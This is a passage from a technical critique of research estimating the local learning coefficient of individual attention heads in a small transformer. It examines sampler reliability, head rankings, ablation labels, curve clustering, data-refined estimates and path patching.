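No theorem explains why the samplers work as well as they do. Proofs that SGLD converges usually assume that the gradient of the log-posterior grows at most linearly with distance. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so this assumption fails for two or more layers. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) also notes that the assumptions behind such results typically fail for the networks of interest.

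These successes apply to attention heads only with reservations. Every test placed the weights at an exact minimum. Deep linear networks also lack some forms of degeneracy. Their coefficient always equals half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of minima, whereas a loss such as u⁴ has a coefficient smaller than that. The SGLD settings were also very different. A direction counts as half constrained at a curvature of 0.000014 in Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark, compared with 6.7 for Wang and colleagues. The tests show that SGLD can recover the coefficient when nβ is large and the pull is weak, but Wang and colleagues did not use it under those conditions.

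### The ordering of heads

Wang and colleagues say that they cannot guarantee their estimates are accurate in transformers, but that they have reason to believe the order is correct. If one head has a higher estimate than another, its true coefficient should also be higher.

The formula does not guarantee that the estimates rank heads correctly. Suppose head A has 100 directions with curvature 100, head B has 500 directions with curvature 1, and the loss is flat in all their other directions. The true coefficients are 50 for A and 250 for B. With nβ = 30 and γ = 200, exact draws give 47 for A and 33 for B, which is the wrong order. Raising nβ to 3,000 gives 50 and 234, which is the right order. For quadratic losses and exact draws, the ranking is correct if one head has at least as many directions as the other above every level of curvature. It may be wrong if one head has a few sharp directions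 and the other has many shallow ones.

The best evidence for Wang and colleagues' claim came later, from Hitchcock and Hoogland, who counted how often two estimates had the same order as the true coefficients. The adaptive samplers did well on this measure over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers. They also began to order the networks correctly at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate values, so estimates can be in the right order even when bias makes their values wrong.

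But the ordering task in this benchmark was probably easier than ordering heads. The networks in the class with about 10 million parameters had between 2 and 20 layers and widths between 500 and 2,000, so their coefficients should vary widely. The heads in a transformer layer all have the same size and may have similar coefficients. Hitchcock and Hoogland also tested only whole-network coefficients on deep linear networks. A test for components would be easy to construct, because the loss is quadratic in one matrix when all the others are frozen. If the inputs vary in every direction, that matrix's coefficient is r₁r₂/2, where r₁ is the rank of the product of the matrices before it and r₂ is the rank of the product of the matrices after it.

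They did test the samplers on a single attention head in their four-layer transformer, with four step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.003. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD gave consistent curves over training across these step sizes, while plain SGLD did not. Wang and colleagues used plain SGLD with a step size of 0.001, which is within this range. Their curves may still be right, because their network was different and the test had no true value to compare the estimates with. But the result is a reason to check whether a difference between two heads persists when the step size changes.

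More recent work has switched to the preconditioned sampler. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses it with the same estimator, and *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) uses it to estimate a related quantity from the same kind of draws. The latter paper looks for settings that keep the sampling stable at every checkpoint, then inspects how the loss changes along each chain.

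Stability is necessary but not sufficient for an accurate estimate. For example, a very strong pull towards the trained weights keeps the chain stable but pushes the contribution of most directions towards zero. A better test of a ranking is to repeat the estimates at several values of nβ and γ. If two heads change places, their order at any one setting is weak evidence of which has the higher coefficient.

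## Do heads with different functions follow different curves during training?

Wang and colleagues estimated the weight-refined LLC of all sixteen heads in the two-layer network at checkpoints throughout training, using text from the training distribution. The curves are similar at first and then diverge. By the end of training, heads with the same function tend to have similar values. Their whole curves also have similar heights and shapes, and change direction at similar training steps.

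The values reach roughly 80 in layer 0 and 50 in layer 1, far below the ceiling of 15,360 for a head. Much of this gap may come from the sampling settings, which give little weight to shallow directions. An estimate of 40 could come from 80 tightly constrained directions, or from a curvature of 0.017 in each of the 30,720 directions that can affect the head's predictions. The curves are therefore more useful for comparing heads, or checkpoints of one head, than for counting constrained directions.

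The early similarity is unsurprising, because every head starts with random weights and no role. Researchers using other methods have also found that heads behave alike at first and separate later. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) describes a competitive phase, in which all heads focus on the statistically most important positions, followed by a cooperative phase, in which they specialize in different patterns. In its simplified regression model, nearly identical heads converge on the dominant pattern until one starts to learn a new pattern and the others compensate. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) sorted the heads of a language model by their part in recalling facts, and found that they take on broad roles first and diversify later. Neither paper used the LLC, so they support this order but don't show that the LLC tracks it.

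### Assigning functions by ablation

To test whether heads with different functions have different curves, Wang and colleagues had to label each head's function without using the curves. They labeled each head as follows.

1. Replace the head's output with its average over the data set.
2. Take 100,000 samples of training text and find the 1,000 tokens whose loss rises most.
3. For each of these tokens, note which token in the text receives most of the head's attention.
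4. Compare the token and its context with four patterns, in a fixed order, and stop at the first match.

The patterns, in order, are:

- **Induction:** the token completes a sequence that has already occurred in the text, and the head attends most to the token that its part in an induction circuit would require.
- **Dyck:** the token closes an earlier opener, and any brackets in between are properly nested. The definition is wide and includes quotation marks, "neither … nor", and a question word followed by a question mark.
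- **Skip n-gram:** the sequence matches an entry on a prepared list, such as "prevent … from" or the full stops in "N.A.S.A."
- **n-gram:** the stretch of text from the most-attended token to the predicted one occurs in at least two of the cases. It can be of any length.

The order matters because some tokens fit several patterns. For example, a closing bracket in a repeated passage can count as induction, and a token counts as an n-gram only if it fits none of the other three patterns. A multigram head's subtype is the pattern that explains the largest share of its tokens, even if that share is under half. Dyck patterns explain 98% of the tokens for head 1:5, but only 43.2% for 1:3 and 23.4% for 0:7. The label for 0:7 depends partly on reading the remaining cases by hand, many of which were quotation marks that the program had misclassified or text set off by multiple spaces.

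Other parts of the procedure are not fully automatic either. Wang and colleagues compiled the phrasal verbs on the skip n-gram list by looking through affected tokens. They identified the previous-token and induction heads first, with the help of attention scores from earlier work, and separately classified the current-token head, whose purpose they do not yet fully understand.

| Type | Heads | Predictions that ablation harms most |
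|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0:1, 0:4 | Repeated sequences, especially proper nouns (0:1), dates and multiple spaces (0:4) |
| Current-token | 0:5 | Several n-grams and possibly Dyck patterns |
| Induction | 1:6, 1:7 | Repeated sequences |
| Multigram (Dyck) | 0:7, 1:3, 1:5 | Closing brackets and quotation marks; "neither … nor" and similar pairs (1:3) |
| Multigram (other) | 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6, 1:0, 1:1, 1:2, 1:4 | Common phrases, including prepositional phrases (0:0), prices (1:0), sentence openings (1:1, 1:2) and news text (1:4) |

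These labels come from changing a head's output, while the LLC comes from changing its weights, so the method doesn't force them to agree. But the labels describe only the end of training, and each curve covers all 50,000 steps. At step 8,500, heads 0:1, 0:4 and 0:7 all behaved like simple n-gram heads. Head 0:7 was then important for completing words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transformation", but none of these were among its most affected tokens at the end. Head 0:0 spread its attention over the spaces in the preceding text, but had largely stopped doing so by step 50,000.

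Heads also change roles in other language models. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) tracked induction heads and function-vector heads during training. Function-vector heads represent the task that a prompt demonstrates through examples. Many strong function-vector heads first behaved like induction heads, with scores comparable to those of specialized induction heads, but the paper found no heads that changed in the opposite direction. Two heads with different final labels can therefore have performed the same function for part of training, and their curves would probably separate only afterwards.

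### Lower values for simpler algorithms

In layer 1, the heads that carry out a simple algorithm, such as the induction heads and the bracket-matching head 1:5, end training with lower coefficients than the heads that memorize phrases. This fits the interpretation of the LLC as a measure of information, because the induction rule is the same whatever tokens are repeated, whereas a head that completes stock phrases has to store each one.

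Wang and colleagues also found that the final coefficient of a multigram head rises with the number of multigrams it has memorized. They estimated this number by counting the distinct Dyck patterns, skip n-grams and n-grams among the head's 1,000 most affected tokens. Co-author Jesse Hoogland told Filan (2024), in the podcast interview *38.2*, that similar correlations appear elsewhere. He mentioned work by Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob, who varied the size of a task that a network had to memorize and saw the coefficient change with it.

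The count is a rough measure of what a head has stored. It can't exceed 1,000, and it leaves out any sequence that matters less to the loss than the top 1,000 tokens. The counting rules also give bracket-matching heads lower counts. An n-gram is identified by its exact tokens, but a Dyck pattern is identified only by its opener and closer, so all pairs of round brackets count as one pattern whatever stands between them. A head such as 1:5, with 98% of its tokens in Dyck patterns, was therefore bound to have a low count. This builds part of the correlation into the definition, though the rule is defensible because a bracket-matching head does have few patterns to store. Two of the only six multigram heads in layer 1 are Dyck heads, and they could account for much of the trend. A more convincing test would look at the other four alone, or at many more heads.

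The estimator also does not guarantee that more sequences give a higher value. Suppose each memorized sequence constrains its own direction, with a curvature proportional to how often it occurs. At the settings Wang and colleagues used, the contributions would be as follows.

| Sequences stored | Curvature of each | Total contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 rare | 0.05 | 0.037 |
| 1 ten times as common | 0.5 | 0.035 |
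| 10 rare, with a much steeper loss | 50 | 4.4 |
| 1 ten times as common, with a much steeper loss | 500 | 0.49 |

When the curvatures are low, ten rare sequences add about as much to the estimate as one common sequence, so the estimate reflects the total frequency of the head's sequences. It reflects the number of different sequences only when the curvatures are high. The observed correlation would be easier to interpret if it held at a larger inverse temperature, where more directions contribute their full one half.

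### Clustering the curves

Heads of the same type look alike on the plots, and Wang and colleagues checked this impression with four clustering algorithms, applied to each layer separately:

- Euclidean K-means compares the values of two curves checkpoint by checkpoint.
- K-means with dynamic time warping can stretch the curves in time, so that similar changes at different steps still count as similar.
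- Hierarchical clustering starts with every curve on its own and repeatedly merges groups, keeping the variation within groups as small as possible.
- Shape-based K-means ignores differences in height and scale.

For each head, Wang and colleagues joined its weight-refined curve on the Pile to its curve on code from GitHub, then clustered the combined series. The induction heads respond differently to code, which gives the algorithms more information for separating them. The four algorithms largely agreed on the joined curves. When Wang and colleagues used only the Pile, the shape-based method did best.

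In layer 1, all four algorithms separate the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. With more clusters, the multigram heads split into three pairs. The two Dyck heads, 1:3 and 1:5, form one pair. The others are 1:1 with 1:2 and 1:0 with 1:4. Wang and colleagues say the distinction between these last two pairs is not obvious from the tokens the heads affect, although both 1:1 and 1:2 help predict the spaces between sentences and the tokens that follow.

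The clusters match the functional types less closely in layer 0. With two clusters, the multigram head 0:0 is grouped with the current-token head 0:5 and both previous-token heads. With three, either 0:0 or 0:5 leaves that group, depending on the algorithm, and the other stays with the previous-token heads. A further cluster separates 0:7 from the other multigram heads. These divisions are reasonable, since 0:0 began as a head that attended to spaces and 0:7 became a Dyck head. But they support Wang and colleagues' claim that the clusters coincide with the functional types only if one allows exceptions for heads with an unusual history.

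In layer 1, "multigram" is the leftover category, so agreement with the types means only that the algorithms separated the two induction heads from everything else. Choosing two of the eight heads at random would find the right pair with probability 1/28. Dividing the other six heads into pairs at random would then put the two Dyck heads together with probability 1/5. The probability of both matches occurring by chance is therefore 1/140.

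That calculation is generous because it assumes the number of clusters was fixed in advance. Wang and colleagues chose it by looking at the curves, using three and four clusters for layer 0 and two and four for layer 1. They also tried three standard scores of cluster quality, including the silhouette score, which measures how much closer each curve is to its own group than to the others. None worked well, which they attribute to having only eight curves per layer and to the scores comparing distances when shape seems to matter more. The agreement between the four algorithms adds little evidence because they all used the same eight curves. Standardizing the curves beforehand barely changed the clusters, which is more reassuring.

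The clustering also does not show that the LLC is needed to tell heads apart. Hoogland told Filan that the heads have distinct developmental signatures, but he thought a number of other techniques could cluster them too.

### Three more training runs

New training runs provide a better test, because the clusters already exist before the new curves are measured. Wang and colleagues did three more runs, which produced the same kinds of head but in different positions.

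| Run | Current-token | Previous-token | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 0:5 | 0:1, 0:4 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:6 | 0:1 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:2 | 0:4 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:6 | 0:0, 0:3 | 1:1, 1:3 |

Two of the four runs produced only one previous-token head and one induction head, and their remaining heads all appear to be multigram heads. The coefficients of the multigram heads start to decrease after LM2 in every run, even in those without an LM3 stage, so the coefficients of individual heads can fall without a visible fall in the whole-network coefficient.

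Wang and colleagues then assigned each head in the new runs to one of the shape-based clusters from the original run. They report that the clusters generalize, with some exceptions. In run 2, with three clusters for layer 0, a previous-token head fell into the current-token cluster. In run 3, the current-token head did not separate from the other heads.

Both of these errors are in layer 0, where the original clusters were already less clear. If the layer 1 clusters picked out exactly the induction heads in all three new runs, the probability of doing equally well by choosing the right number of heads at random would be 1 in 8 × 8 × 28 = 1,792. Such a match would be much stronger evidence than the original clustering, since nobody could adjust the clusters to fit the new curves. It would still concern only the distinction between induction heads and other heads, in networks with the same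 architecture and training data.

The transfer test also uses only the shape of the curves and ignores their height, so success in a new run does not show that induction heads end with lower values there or that the final coefficient rises with the number of multigrams. Testing those claims would require repeating the token analysis on the new networks and comparing the results with their final coefficients.

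### What a rise or a fall might mean

Many of the curves rise and later fall. Wang and colleagues interpret the rise as a period of rapid specialization, when the head acquires information, and the fall as a period of refinement. Other researchers have described similar sequences as memorization followed by forgetting, compression or cleanup. Wang and colleagues prefer to avoid the words "memorization" and "forgetting" because they consider their precise meaning unclear.

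Their most direct evidence is that the coefficients of the multigram heads begin to fall after LM2, the stage when the model learns multigrams, in all four runs. In the original run, some heads also lose patterns they used to predict, as 0:7 did with "Fitzgerald". Some patterns move from layer-0 heads to layer-1 heads, which suggests that the two layers may be dividing the work differently.

This is consistent with refinement but does not test it closely. The lists of affected tokens come from two checkpoints, at steps 8,500 and 50,000, but the coefficients rise and fall between them. If falling coefficients reflect discarded patterns, the number of distinct patterns should fall at the same steps as the coefficient, and the heads with the largest drops should lose the most patterns. Counting patterns at a dozen checkpoints would be enough to test this.

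Some of the movement could come from learning elsewhere in the network, which can change a head's coefficient. Early in training, the checkpoints are also far from a minimum, and the remaining gradient lowers the estimate. If the gradient shrinks later in training, the estimate rises without the head having learned anything more. Neither effect obviously explains why heads of the same type follow similar curves, but either could alter the height of a peak or the step at which it occurs.

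The rest of the argument is by analogy. Wang and colleagues compare the curves with the development of the brain, which first produces too many synapses and then prunes them according to use. They also cite a 2019 study by Achille and colleagues, in which the information in the weights of vision networks, measured by the trace of the Fisher information matrix, first increased and then decreased. Interfering with training during the increase did disproportionate damage to final performance. A similar experiment on attention heads could withhold a kind of text while a head's coefficient is rising, restore it later, and check whether the head is permanently worse at the patterns in that text. If withholding the text while the coefficient is falling did less harm, the comparison with critical periods would have some support from attention heads themselves.

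In theoretical work from 2018, Achille and Soatto showed that quantities similar to the LLC limit how much a network's activations can reveal about its inputs. A falling coefficient would then be consistent with a head discarding irrelevant detail, but would not prove it, because the limit can fall while the amount of information stays the same. Wang and colleagues present this connection as a direction for future work, since nobody had yet extended the result to singular learning theory.

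In a much simpler network, heads specialize while the coefficient falls rather than rises. *Measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers* reports on attention-only transformers that learn to sort lists of ten numbers. In a network with two heads, the LLC of the whole network peaks and begins to fall at around step 1,000. As it falls, the heads divide the numbers between them, each handling certain ranges. The paper's proposed explanation is that two heads that each handle part of the vocabulary form a simpler solution than two heads that both handle all of it.

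Variations on the experiment make that interpretation uncertain too. A network with a single head also shows a somewhat weaker drop, even though it has no other head to share the work with. When the training data contain noise, the heads settle into opposite roles and the coefficient does not fall. With three heads, all of them share the vocabulary at the peak, but afterwards two take over the sorting while the third produces roughly the negative of their combined output. The size of the drop is not proportional to the degree of specialization, and the post states that there is no conclusive evidence that specialization causes the drop.

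These results concern the coefficient of the whole network, so they do not contradict Wang and colleagues' results for individual heads. A head in the language model specializes by accumulating patterns, which would probably raise its own coefficient. In the sorting network, a head specializes by giving up part of a task it shares with another head, so its coefficient would probably fall. Estimating the coefficient of each head in the sorting network would be an easy way to check this, because the network is tiny and its final algorithm is largely understood.

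## What do data subsets show about what a head does and when it forms?

A head's coefficient on the full training data depends on every pattern the head helps to predict, so it cannot show which patterns matter most. To help separate them, Wang and colleagues estimated the same coefficients on code from GitHub. They predicted that a head specialized in multigrams that are rare in code would have a lower coefficient on code than on the full training data, and that an induction head would have a higher one because code is very repetitive.

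They report that both predictions were correct. On code, changing the weights of the layer-1 multigram heads raises the loss significantly less than changing the weights of the induction heads.

Head 1:5 would allow a sharper test. It matches brackets, which are common in code, so its coefficient should fall less on code than that of head 1:4, which helps to predict news text. Wang and colleagues discuss the layer-1 multigram heads only as a group, so this remains to be checked.

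### Two induction heads that separate on code

The two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, have nearly identical coefficients on the full data at the end of training, but 1:6 has a clearly higher coefficient on code. Wang and colleagues inferred that 1:6 had specialized further, in the kinds of repeated sequence common in code.

They checked this by comparing the tokens in the training text whose predictions worsen most when each head is ablated. The tokens that depend on head 1:6 more often belong to repeated sequences with punctuation and special characters, while those that depend on head 1:7 are less syntactic.

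This is useful evidence because the prediction came before the check. But Wang and colleagues compared examples by eye. They already had the 1,000 most affected tokens for each head, so they could have counted how many were punctuation marks. Ablating each head on GitHub text and comparing the increases in loss would be even more direct.

At the sampling settings used here, an estimate depends on how often a pattern occurs, so the gap on code also does not mean that 1:6 stores more information than 1:7. The table shows three imaginary heads, each with one direction that affects one pattern. The curvature of the loss in that direction is proportional to the pattern's frequency, and the contributions use nβ = 30 and γ = 200.

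| Pattern | Curvature, full data | Contribution | Curvature, code | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated punctuation | 2 | 0.115 | 6 | 0.237 |
| Repeated names | 2 | 0.115 | 2 | 0.115 |
| A stock phrase from prose | 2 | 0.115 | 0.5 | 0.035 |

The first two heads have equal estimates on the full data but different estimates on code, where the third head's estimate falls. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern, and here it comes entirely from the frequencies. The true coefficient of each direction is 1/2 on both kinds of text, so a higher estimate on code is better read as a sign that predictions of code depend more on the head.

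Another possible cause is that the trained weights are not at a minimum of the loss on code. The leftover gradient lowers estimates, so it could produce some of the fall for the multigram heads. It doesn't easily explain the rise for the induction heads, which makes the rise more convincing than the fall. It could still widen the gap between heads 1:6 and 1:7 if the gradient on code is larger for 1:7.

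Wang and colleagues also suggest that code may have significantly influenced how 1:6 developed. The coefficients cannot establish this, because they measure how the loss on code depends on the finished head. A head that learned to repeat punctuation from tables and web addresses would also be useful for code. One could test the suggestion by training the network on the same data without the code and checking whether a head like 1:6 still forms.

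### When each induction head forms

The code curve for 1:6 reaches its inflection point and its peak several thousand steps later than the code curve for 1:7. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that 1:7 forms first.

To check the dates, they used Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score, which is the average loss at the 500th token of a text minus the average loss at the 50th. If the loss is 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, the score is −0.4. The score falls as the model gets better at using earlier text, which induction heads allow it to do.

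Both heads can lower the score, so the ordinary score cannot show when each one starts to work. Wang and colleagues therefore ablated one head at each checkpoint and recomputed the score. With 1:7 ablated, any further improvement from induction has to come from 1:6, so the score drops when 1:6 starts to work.

| Head or heads whose weights vary | Score used for comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
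| 1:6 | Score with 1:7 ablated | The drop coincides with the peak of the code curve for 1:6 |
| 1:7 | Score with 1:6 ablated | The drop coincides with the peak of the code curve for 1:7 |
| 1:6 and 1:7 together | Ordinary score | The drop ends at the peak of the joint code curve |

Wang and colleagues generally associate such turning points with a structure or behavior that has finished developing. On this reading, a head's coefficient rises while the head learns to continue repeated sequences and stops rising once it can.

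The agreement is informative because the two measurements treat the other head differently. The score for 1:6 is measured in a network without a working 1:7, while its coefficient is measured with 1:7 intact. If 1:7 could fully replace 1:6, changing the weights of 1:6 would barely affect the loss, so the coefficient of 1:6 would stay low even after the head had learned to continue repeated sequences. The peak of its code curve suggests that 1:7 does not make 1:6 redundant on code.

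The score is less specific than the coefficients because it includes any improvement between tokens 50 and 500, whichever head is responsible, and the multigram heads can also use earlier text. A more specific check would ablate one induction head and measure the loss only on tokens that complete a repeated sequence.

The result is also based on two heads in one training run. Of the three additional runs, only run 4 could show a second pair forming at different times. Runs 2 and 3 have one induction head each, so they allow a simpler test that needs no ablation. In each of these runs, the head's code curve should peak when the ordinary score drops.

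If the delay is real, the LM4 stage contains two events, separated by several thousand of its 8,500 steps. The curve for the whole network shows one period of growth, and even the joint curve for the two heads has one turning point that matches the ordinary score. One has to measure the heads separately to see that they form at different times.

### Whole-network curves on other kinds of text

Wang and colleagues also changed the data without restricting the weights. They estimated the coefficient of the whole network throughout training on four groups of data:

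- **General corpora:** the Pile, Wikitext (Wikipedia articles) and TinyStories (simple stories generated by language models).
- **Scientific fields:** abstracts of papers in mathematics, physics, computer science and economics.
- **Human languages:** web text in languages with a Latin alphabet, because the network's small vocabulary covers other scripts poorly.
- **Programming languages:** samples of code from GitHub.

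Except for code, text in another language or from another field gives a curve that looks like a vertically shifted copy of the original, rising and falling at roughly the same steps. The curve for scientific abstracts differs a little more, with an especially pronounced fall during LM3 that continues further into LM4.

The scientific curves are clearly ordered by height, with mathematics highest, followed by computer science, physics and economics. Wang and colleagues write that this order does not surprise them, presumably because they expect mathematical text to require more complex predictions. But differences in the steepness of the loss could produce the same order.

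When all the weights vary, data refinement therefore reveals little more about the timing of development. For most kinds of text, it mainly changes the height of the LLC curve. It cannot show where in the network a difference arises, and changes elsewhere can easily hide a change in one small head.

Code is the exception because the development of induction stands out in its curve. Head 1:6 depends more on code than head 1:7 does, but this difference appears only when one restricts both the weights and the data. The whole-network curve on code cannot show it, and neither can the two heads' final coefficients on the full data, which are almost equal.

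The stage boundaries also move slightly on some data sets. The fall during LM3 flattens out for TinyStories, the human languages and the programming languages. For the other data sets, it runs from about step 5,500 to 8,000 instead of 6,500 to 8,500. Wang and colleagues think the likely cause is a change in the inverse temperature nβ, from 23 for the original curve to 30 for the new ones.

That explanation is plausible for the earlier dates, since with γ at 200 the change in nβ lowers from 8.7 to 6.7 the curvature at which a direction counts as half constrained. It explains the flattening less well, because all the new curves use the same nβ and only some of them flatten. The type of text must matter too, perhaps by changing which directions are steep enough to count. The change in nβ does not affect the comparison of 1:6 with 1:7, because both curves use the same settings.

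### Smaller changes to the data

Moving from the full training data to pure code is a large change, so the trained weights may not be at a minimum. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the same small network with a smaller change, mixing 10% of another data set into the training data and estimating how each head would respond. They did this for 13 subsets of the Pile, including court opinions, patents and emails, and for the GitHub data from the earlier experiment.

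They call the response a susceptibility. To estimate it, they draw random settings of one head's weights near their trained values, using the original training data. For each draw, they compute the rise in training loss and how much the rise in loss on the mixture differs from it. The susceptibility is minus the covariance between these two quantities. The same draws can be reused for every data set, since a new one only requires computing its loss at each draw.

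Baker and colleagues describe the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the refined LLC, but the two can have opposite signs. Suppose adding code to the data makes the loss steeper in one direction. The head's data-refined LLC goes up because that direction is more tightly constrained. The randomly sampled weights also stay closer to the trained weights in that direction, so the loss on the original data rises less than before. The susceptibility measures this change in the loss on the original data, so it is negative.

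This fits how Baker and colleagues interpret the sign. After subtracting each head's average, they take a negative value to mean that the head helps predict a token, and a positive value to mean that it suppresses the token in favor of others. They can assign a value to every token because the susceptibility for a data set is an average over its tokens. In their estimates, the token averages correlate with the values for whole data sets at 0.958.

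The token values show how hard it is to interpret a head's response to code. Much of the previous-token head 0:1's unusually negative susceptibility on GitHub comes from spaces, which code uses for indentation, so it does not necessarily mean that the head specializes in syntax. In a sample of about 163,000 GitHub tokens, 43,000 were spaces, and the average susceptibility to a space was −1.89 for head 0:1 and −1.49 for head 0:0. Spaces therefore account for about 17,000 of the 60,000-point difference between the two heads' negative totals.

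Baker and colleagues consider this a primary reason why 0:1 stands out on GitHub, but it explains less than a third of the gap. Spaces are also common in the court opinions (Baker and colleagues counted 32,000), and 0:1 does not stand out there. If the two heads respond to spaces the same way in both data sets, spaces would produce a gap on the court opinions about three quarters as large as the one they produce on code. Something else about code must therefore contribute.

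A head's susceptibility to the same token can vary within a single data set. In discussions from the technology forum Hacker News, head 1:7 has positive susceptibility to a slash in a web address and negative susceptibility to a slash between alternatives, as in "his/her". An average over the data set mixes the two. For the same reason, a refined LLC on code cannot show whether head 1:6 matters for all repeated syntax or only for some of it.

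A data set may also fail to separate the heads. General web pages make up about 18% of the Pile, and adding more of them produces only small responses. For head 0:0, the positive token values add up to about 128,000 and the negative ones to about −130,000, so they nearly cancel. Code separates the heads because it changes the frequency of patterns that they respond to differently. A small response to another data set would not show that a head has no specialized role.

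Baker and colleagues also looked for differences between heads without choosing one data set to compare with the rest. They took 20,000 tokens from each data set and applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of heads that account for most of the variation. In both layers, the first component is a response shared by all the heads and related to where words begin and end. It explains 95% of the variance in layer 0 and 99% in layer 1.

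The second component explains only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separates the multigram heads from the induction heads, the previous-token heads and the current-token head. The multigram heads tend to suppress the completion of repeated sequences, while the other heads tend to support it. Baker and colleagues found this division in all four training runs. It supports the contrast between induction and multigram heads that Wang and colleagues observed on code, although both results come from the same network design and similar sampling methods. It does not confirm the difference between heads 1:6 and 1:7, because both fall on the same side of the division.

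These measurements are also too widely spaced to check closely when the two heads form. Baker and colleagues estimated susceptibilities at 29 checkpoints, but only four fall within LM4, at steps 9,000, 10,000, 12,500 and 15,000. A delay of a few thousand steps would span only one or two of the intervals between them.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) extends the analysis of individual tokens to 780,000 tokens, 60,000 from each of 13 Pile subsets, and uses preconditioned SGLD. It records the susceptibility of every attention head for each token. Such data would allow a better test of head 1:6, by comparing its response with that of 1:7 on repeated punctuation in both code and ordinary prose. If 1:6 specializes in syntax, the two heads should differ in both. If they differ only in code, 1:6 depends on something else that code files have in common.

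## Can the coefficients reveal an unknown circuit?

Researchers knew about induction circuits before anyone estimated a coefficient for an induction head, so it would be more impressive if the coefficients led to a circuit that nobody had described. Wang and colleagues report finding one this way, which they call the multigram circuit. In it, multigram heads in layer 0 pass information to multigram heads in layer 1, which use it to predict more complex patterns, such as nested brackets.

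Wang and colleagues looked for cooperation between the layers because more complex multigrams may need heads in both. A transformer can predict bigrams without any attention heads, and a single head can learn that A followed later by B makes C likely. Early in training, the two-layer network behaves like a model with no attention layers, and then like a model with one. It departs from the one-layer model around LM3, so they expected cooperation to begin then. They also thought cooperation might displace some of what the heads had learned about simpler multigrams.

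### A one-layer model as the reference

To measure simple multigrams separately, Wang and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and used its predictions as the target. Its heads can't use one another's output, so its predictions represent the multigrams that a model can learn without combining heads across layers.

At each position in a text, let M be the one-layer model's distribution over the next token and f the two-layer network's. The reference loss is the average over all positions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence

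Σ M(token) · log [M(token) / f(token)],

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The rest of the estimate proceeds as usual.

A data-refined LLC would normally use text generated by the one-layer model. Wang and colleagues compared the two distributions instead, for computational reasons. For a given context, this does not change the coefficient. The divergence equals the average of −log f(token) over tokens drawn from M, minus a term that depends only on M and so stays constant when the head's weights change. The contexts do differ, because they come from existing text.

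The reference loss also penalizes improvements over the one-layer model. Suppose the one-layer model gives two possible tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the two-layer network gives the correct token 0.9 and the other 0.1. The ordinary loss is 0.11 for the two-layer network and 0.69 for the one-layer model. But the two-layer network's reference loss is 0.51, whereas copying the one-layer model would make it zero.

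### An unexpected fall in layer 0

Wang and colleagues compared each head's coefficient under the reference loss with its coefficient under the ordinary loss. A head with a coefficient of 30 under the reference loss and 40 under the ordinary loss, for example, would have a relative difference of −25%. The two sets of curves are similar early in training and begin to separate around LM3. They interpret this separation as a relative loss of information about simple multigrams in all the heads.

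The fall is smallest in the layer-1 multigram heads, whose coefficients under the reference loss are still rising in LM3 and only start to fall in LM5. The group with the larger relative fall contains the previous-token, current-token and induction heads, which makes sense because these heads help to predict simple multigrams at step 8,500 and later take on other roles.

But the group also contains the layer-0 multigram heads, and ablation indicates that these mainly predict multigrams throughout training. Their coefficients under the reference loss begin to fall during LM3, so growth in their ordinary coefficients doesn't fully explain the relative fall. Wang and colleagues inferred that these heads stop predicting simple multigrams and begin to support the heads in layer 1.

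The coefficients may also fall because the two-layer network moves away from a minimum of the reference loss as it improves on the one-layer model, and the resulting gradient lowers the estimates. A head's coefficient could therefore fall even if the head had lost no information about simple multigrams.

This effect should be strongest in heads that do things the one-layer model cannot, because weakening them would bring the predictions closer to the reference. A layer-0 head that had begun to support layer 1 would be an example. The curves may therefore have identified the right heads even if Wang and colleagues' interpretation of the fall is wrong. The gradient is a weaker explanation for why the coefficients of the layer-1 multigram heads keep rising at first, even though those heads also take on new patterns.

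### Patterns that move between heads

The first check was to compare the tokens that each head affects at steps 8,500 and 50,000. Several patterns had moved:

| Pattern | Head involved at step 8,500 | Head involved at step 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| "years ago", "one year ago" | 0:0 | 1:0 |
| "-ago" at the end of a word, as in "Santiago" | 0:0 | 0:0 |
| "than" in comparisons such as "more … than" | 0:7 | 1:1 |
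| Words such as "Fitzgerald" | 0:7 | No longer among the tokens 0:7 affects most |

The "ago" pattern is the clearest case because head 1:0 did not appear to be involved in it at step 8,500. Head 0:0 keeps only the part of the pattern that completes a word.

Head 0:7 changes the most. By the end of training, ablating it harms many of the same predictions as ablating the bracket-matching head 1:5. But head 1:5 attends mainly to the opening bracket or quotation mark, while 0:7 spreads its attention more widely. Wang and colleagues therefore hypothesized, more specifically, that 0:7 switches to passing information forward to layer-1 heads, including 1:5.

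These comparisons support the claim that layer-0 heads give up simple patterns, but they are weaker evidence that the same heads support layer 1. Heads 0:7 and 1:5 could both help predict closing brackets without exchanging information. Head 1:0 could have learned the "ago" pattern independently, making head 0:0's contribution redundant.

Each list also contains only the 1,000 most affected tokens, so a pattern can drop off a head's list because other patterns have become more important, even if the head still helps to predict it. Measuring how much ablating each head raises the loss on every "ago" at several checkpoints would show whether one head's contribution shrinks as the other's grows.

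### Path patching into the bracket head

Wang and colleagues used path patching to test whether head 1:5 uses information from layer 0. Path patching changes the information that flows along one route through a network and leaves the other routes intact.

1. Replace the outputs of the layer-0 multigram heads with their averages, run the network on a sentence, and save the output of 1:5.
2. Run the network on the same sentence with the layer-0 heads intact, but replace the output of 1:5 with the saved one.
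3. Measure how much the loss on the closing token rises.

If the loss rises, it is because head 1:5 produces a worse output without the layer-0 heads. Ablating the layer-0 heads could not show this, because they also affect the predictions directly and through other layer-1 heads.

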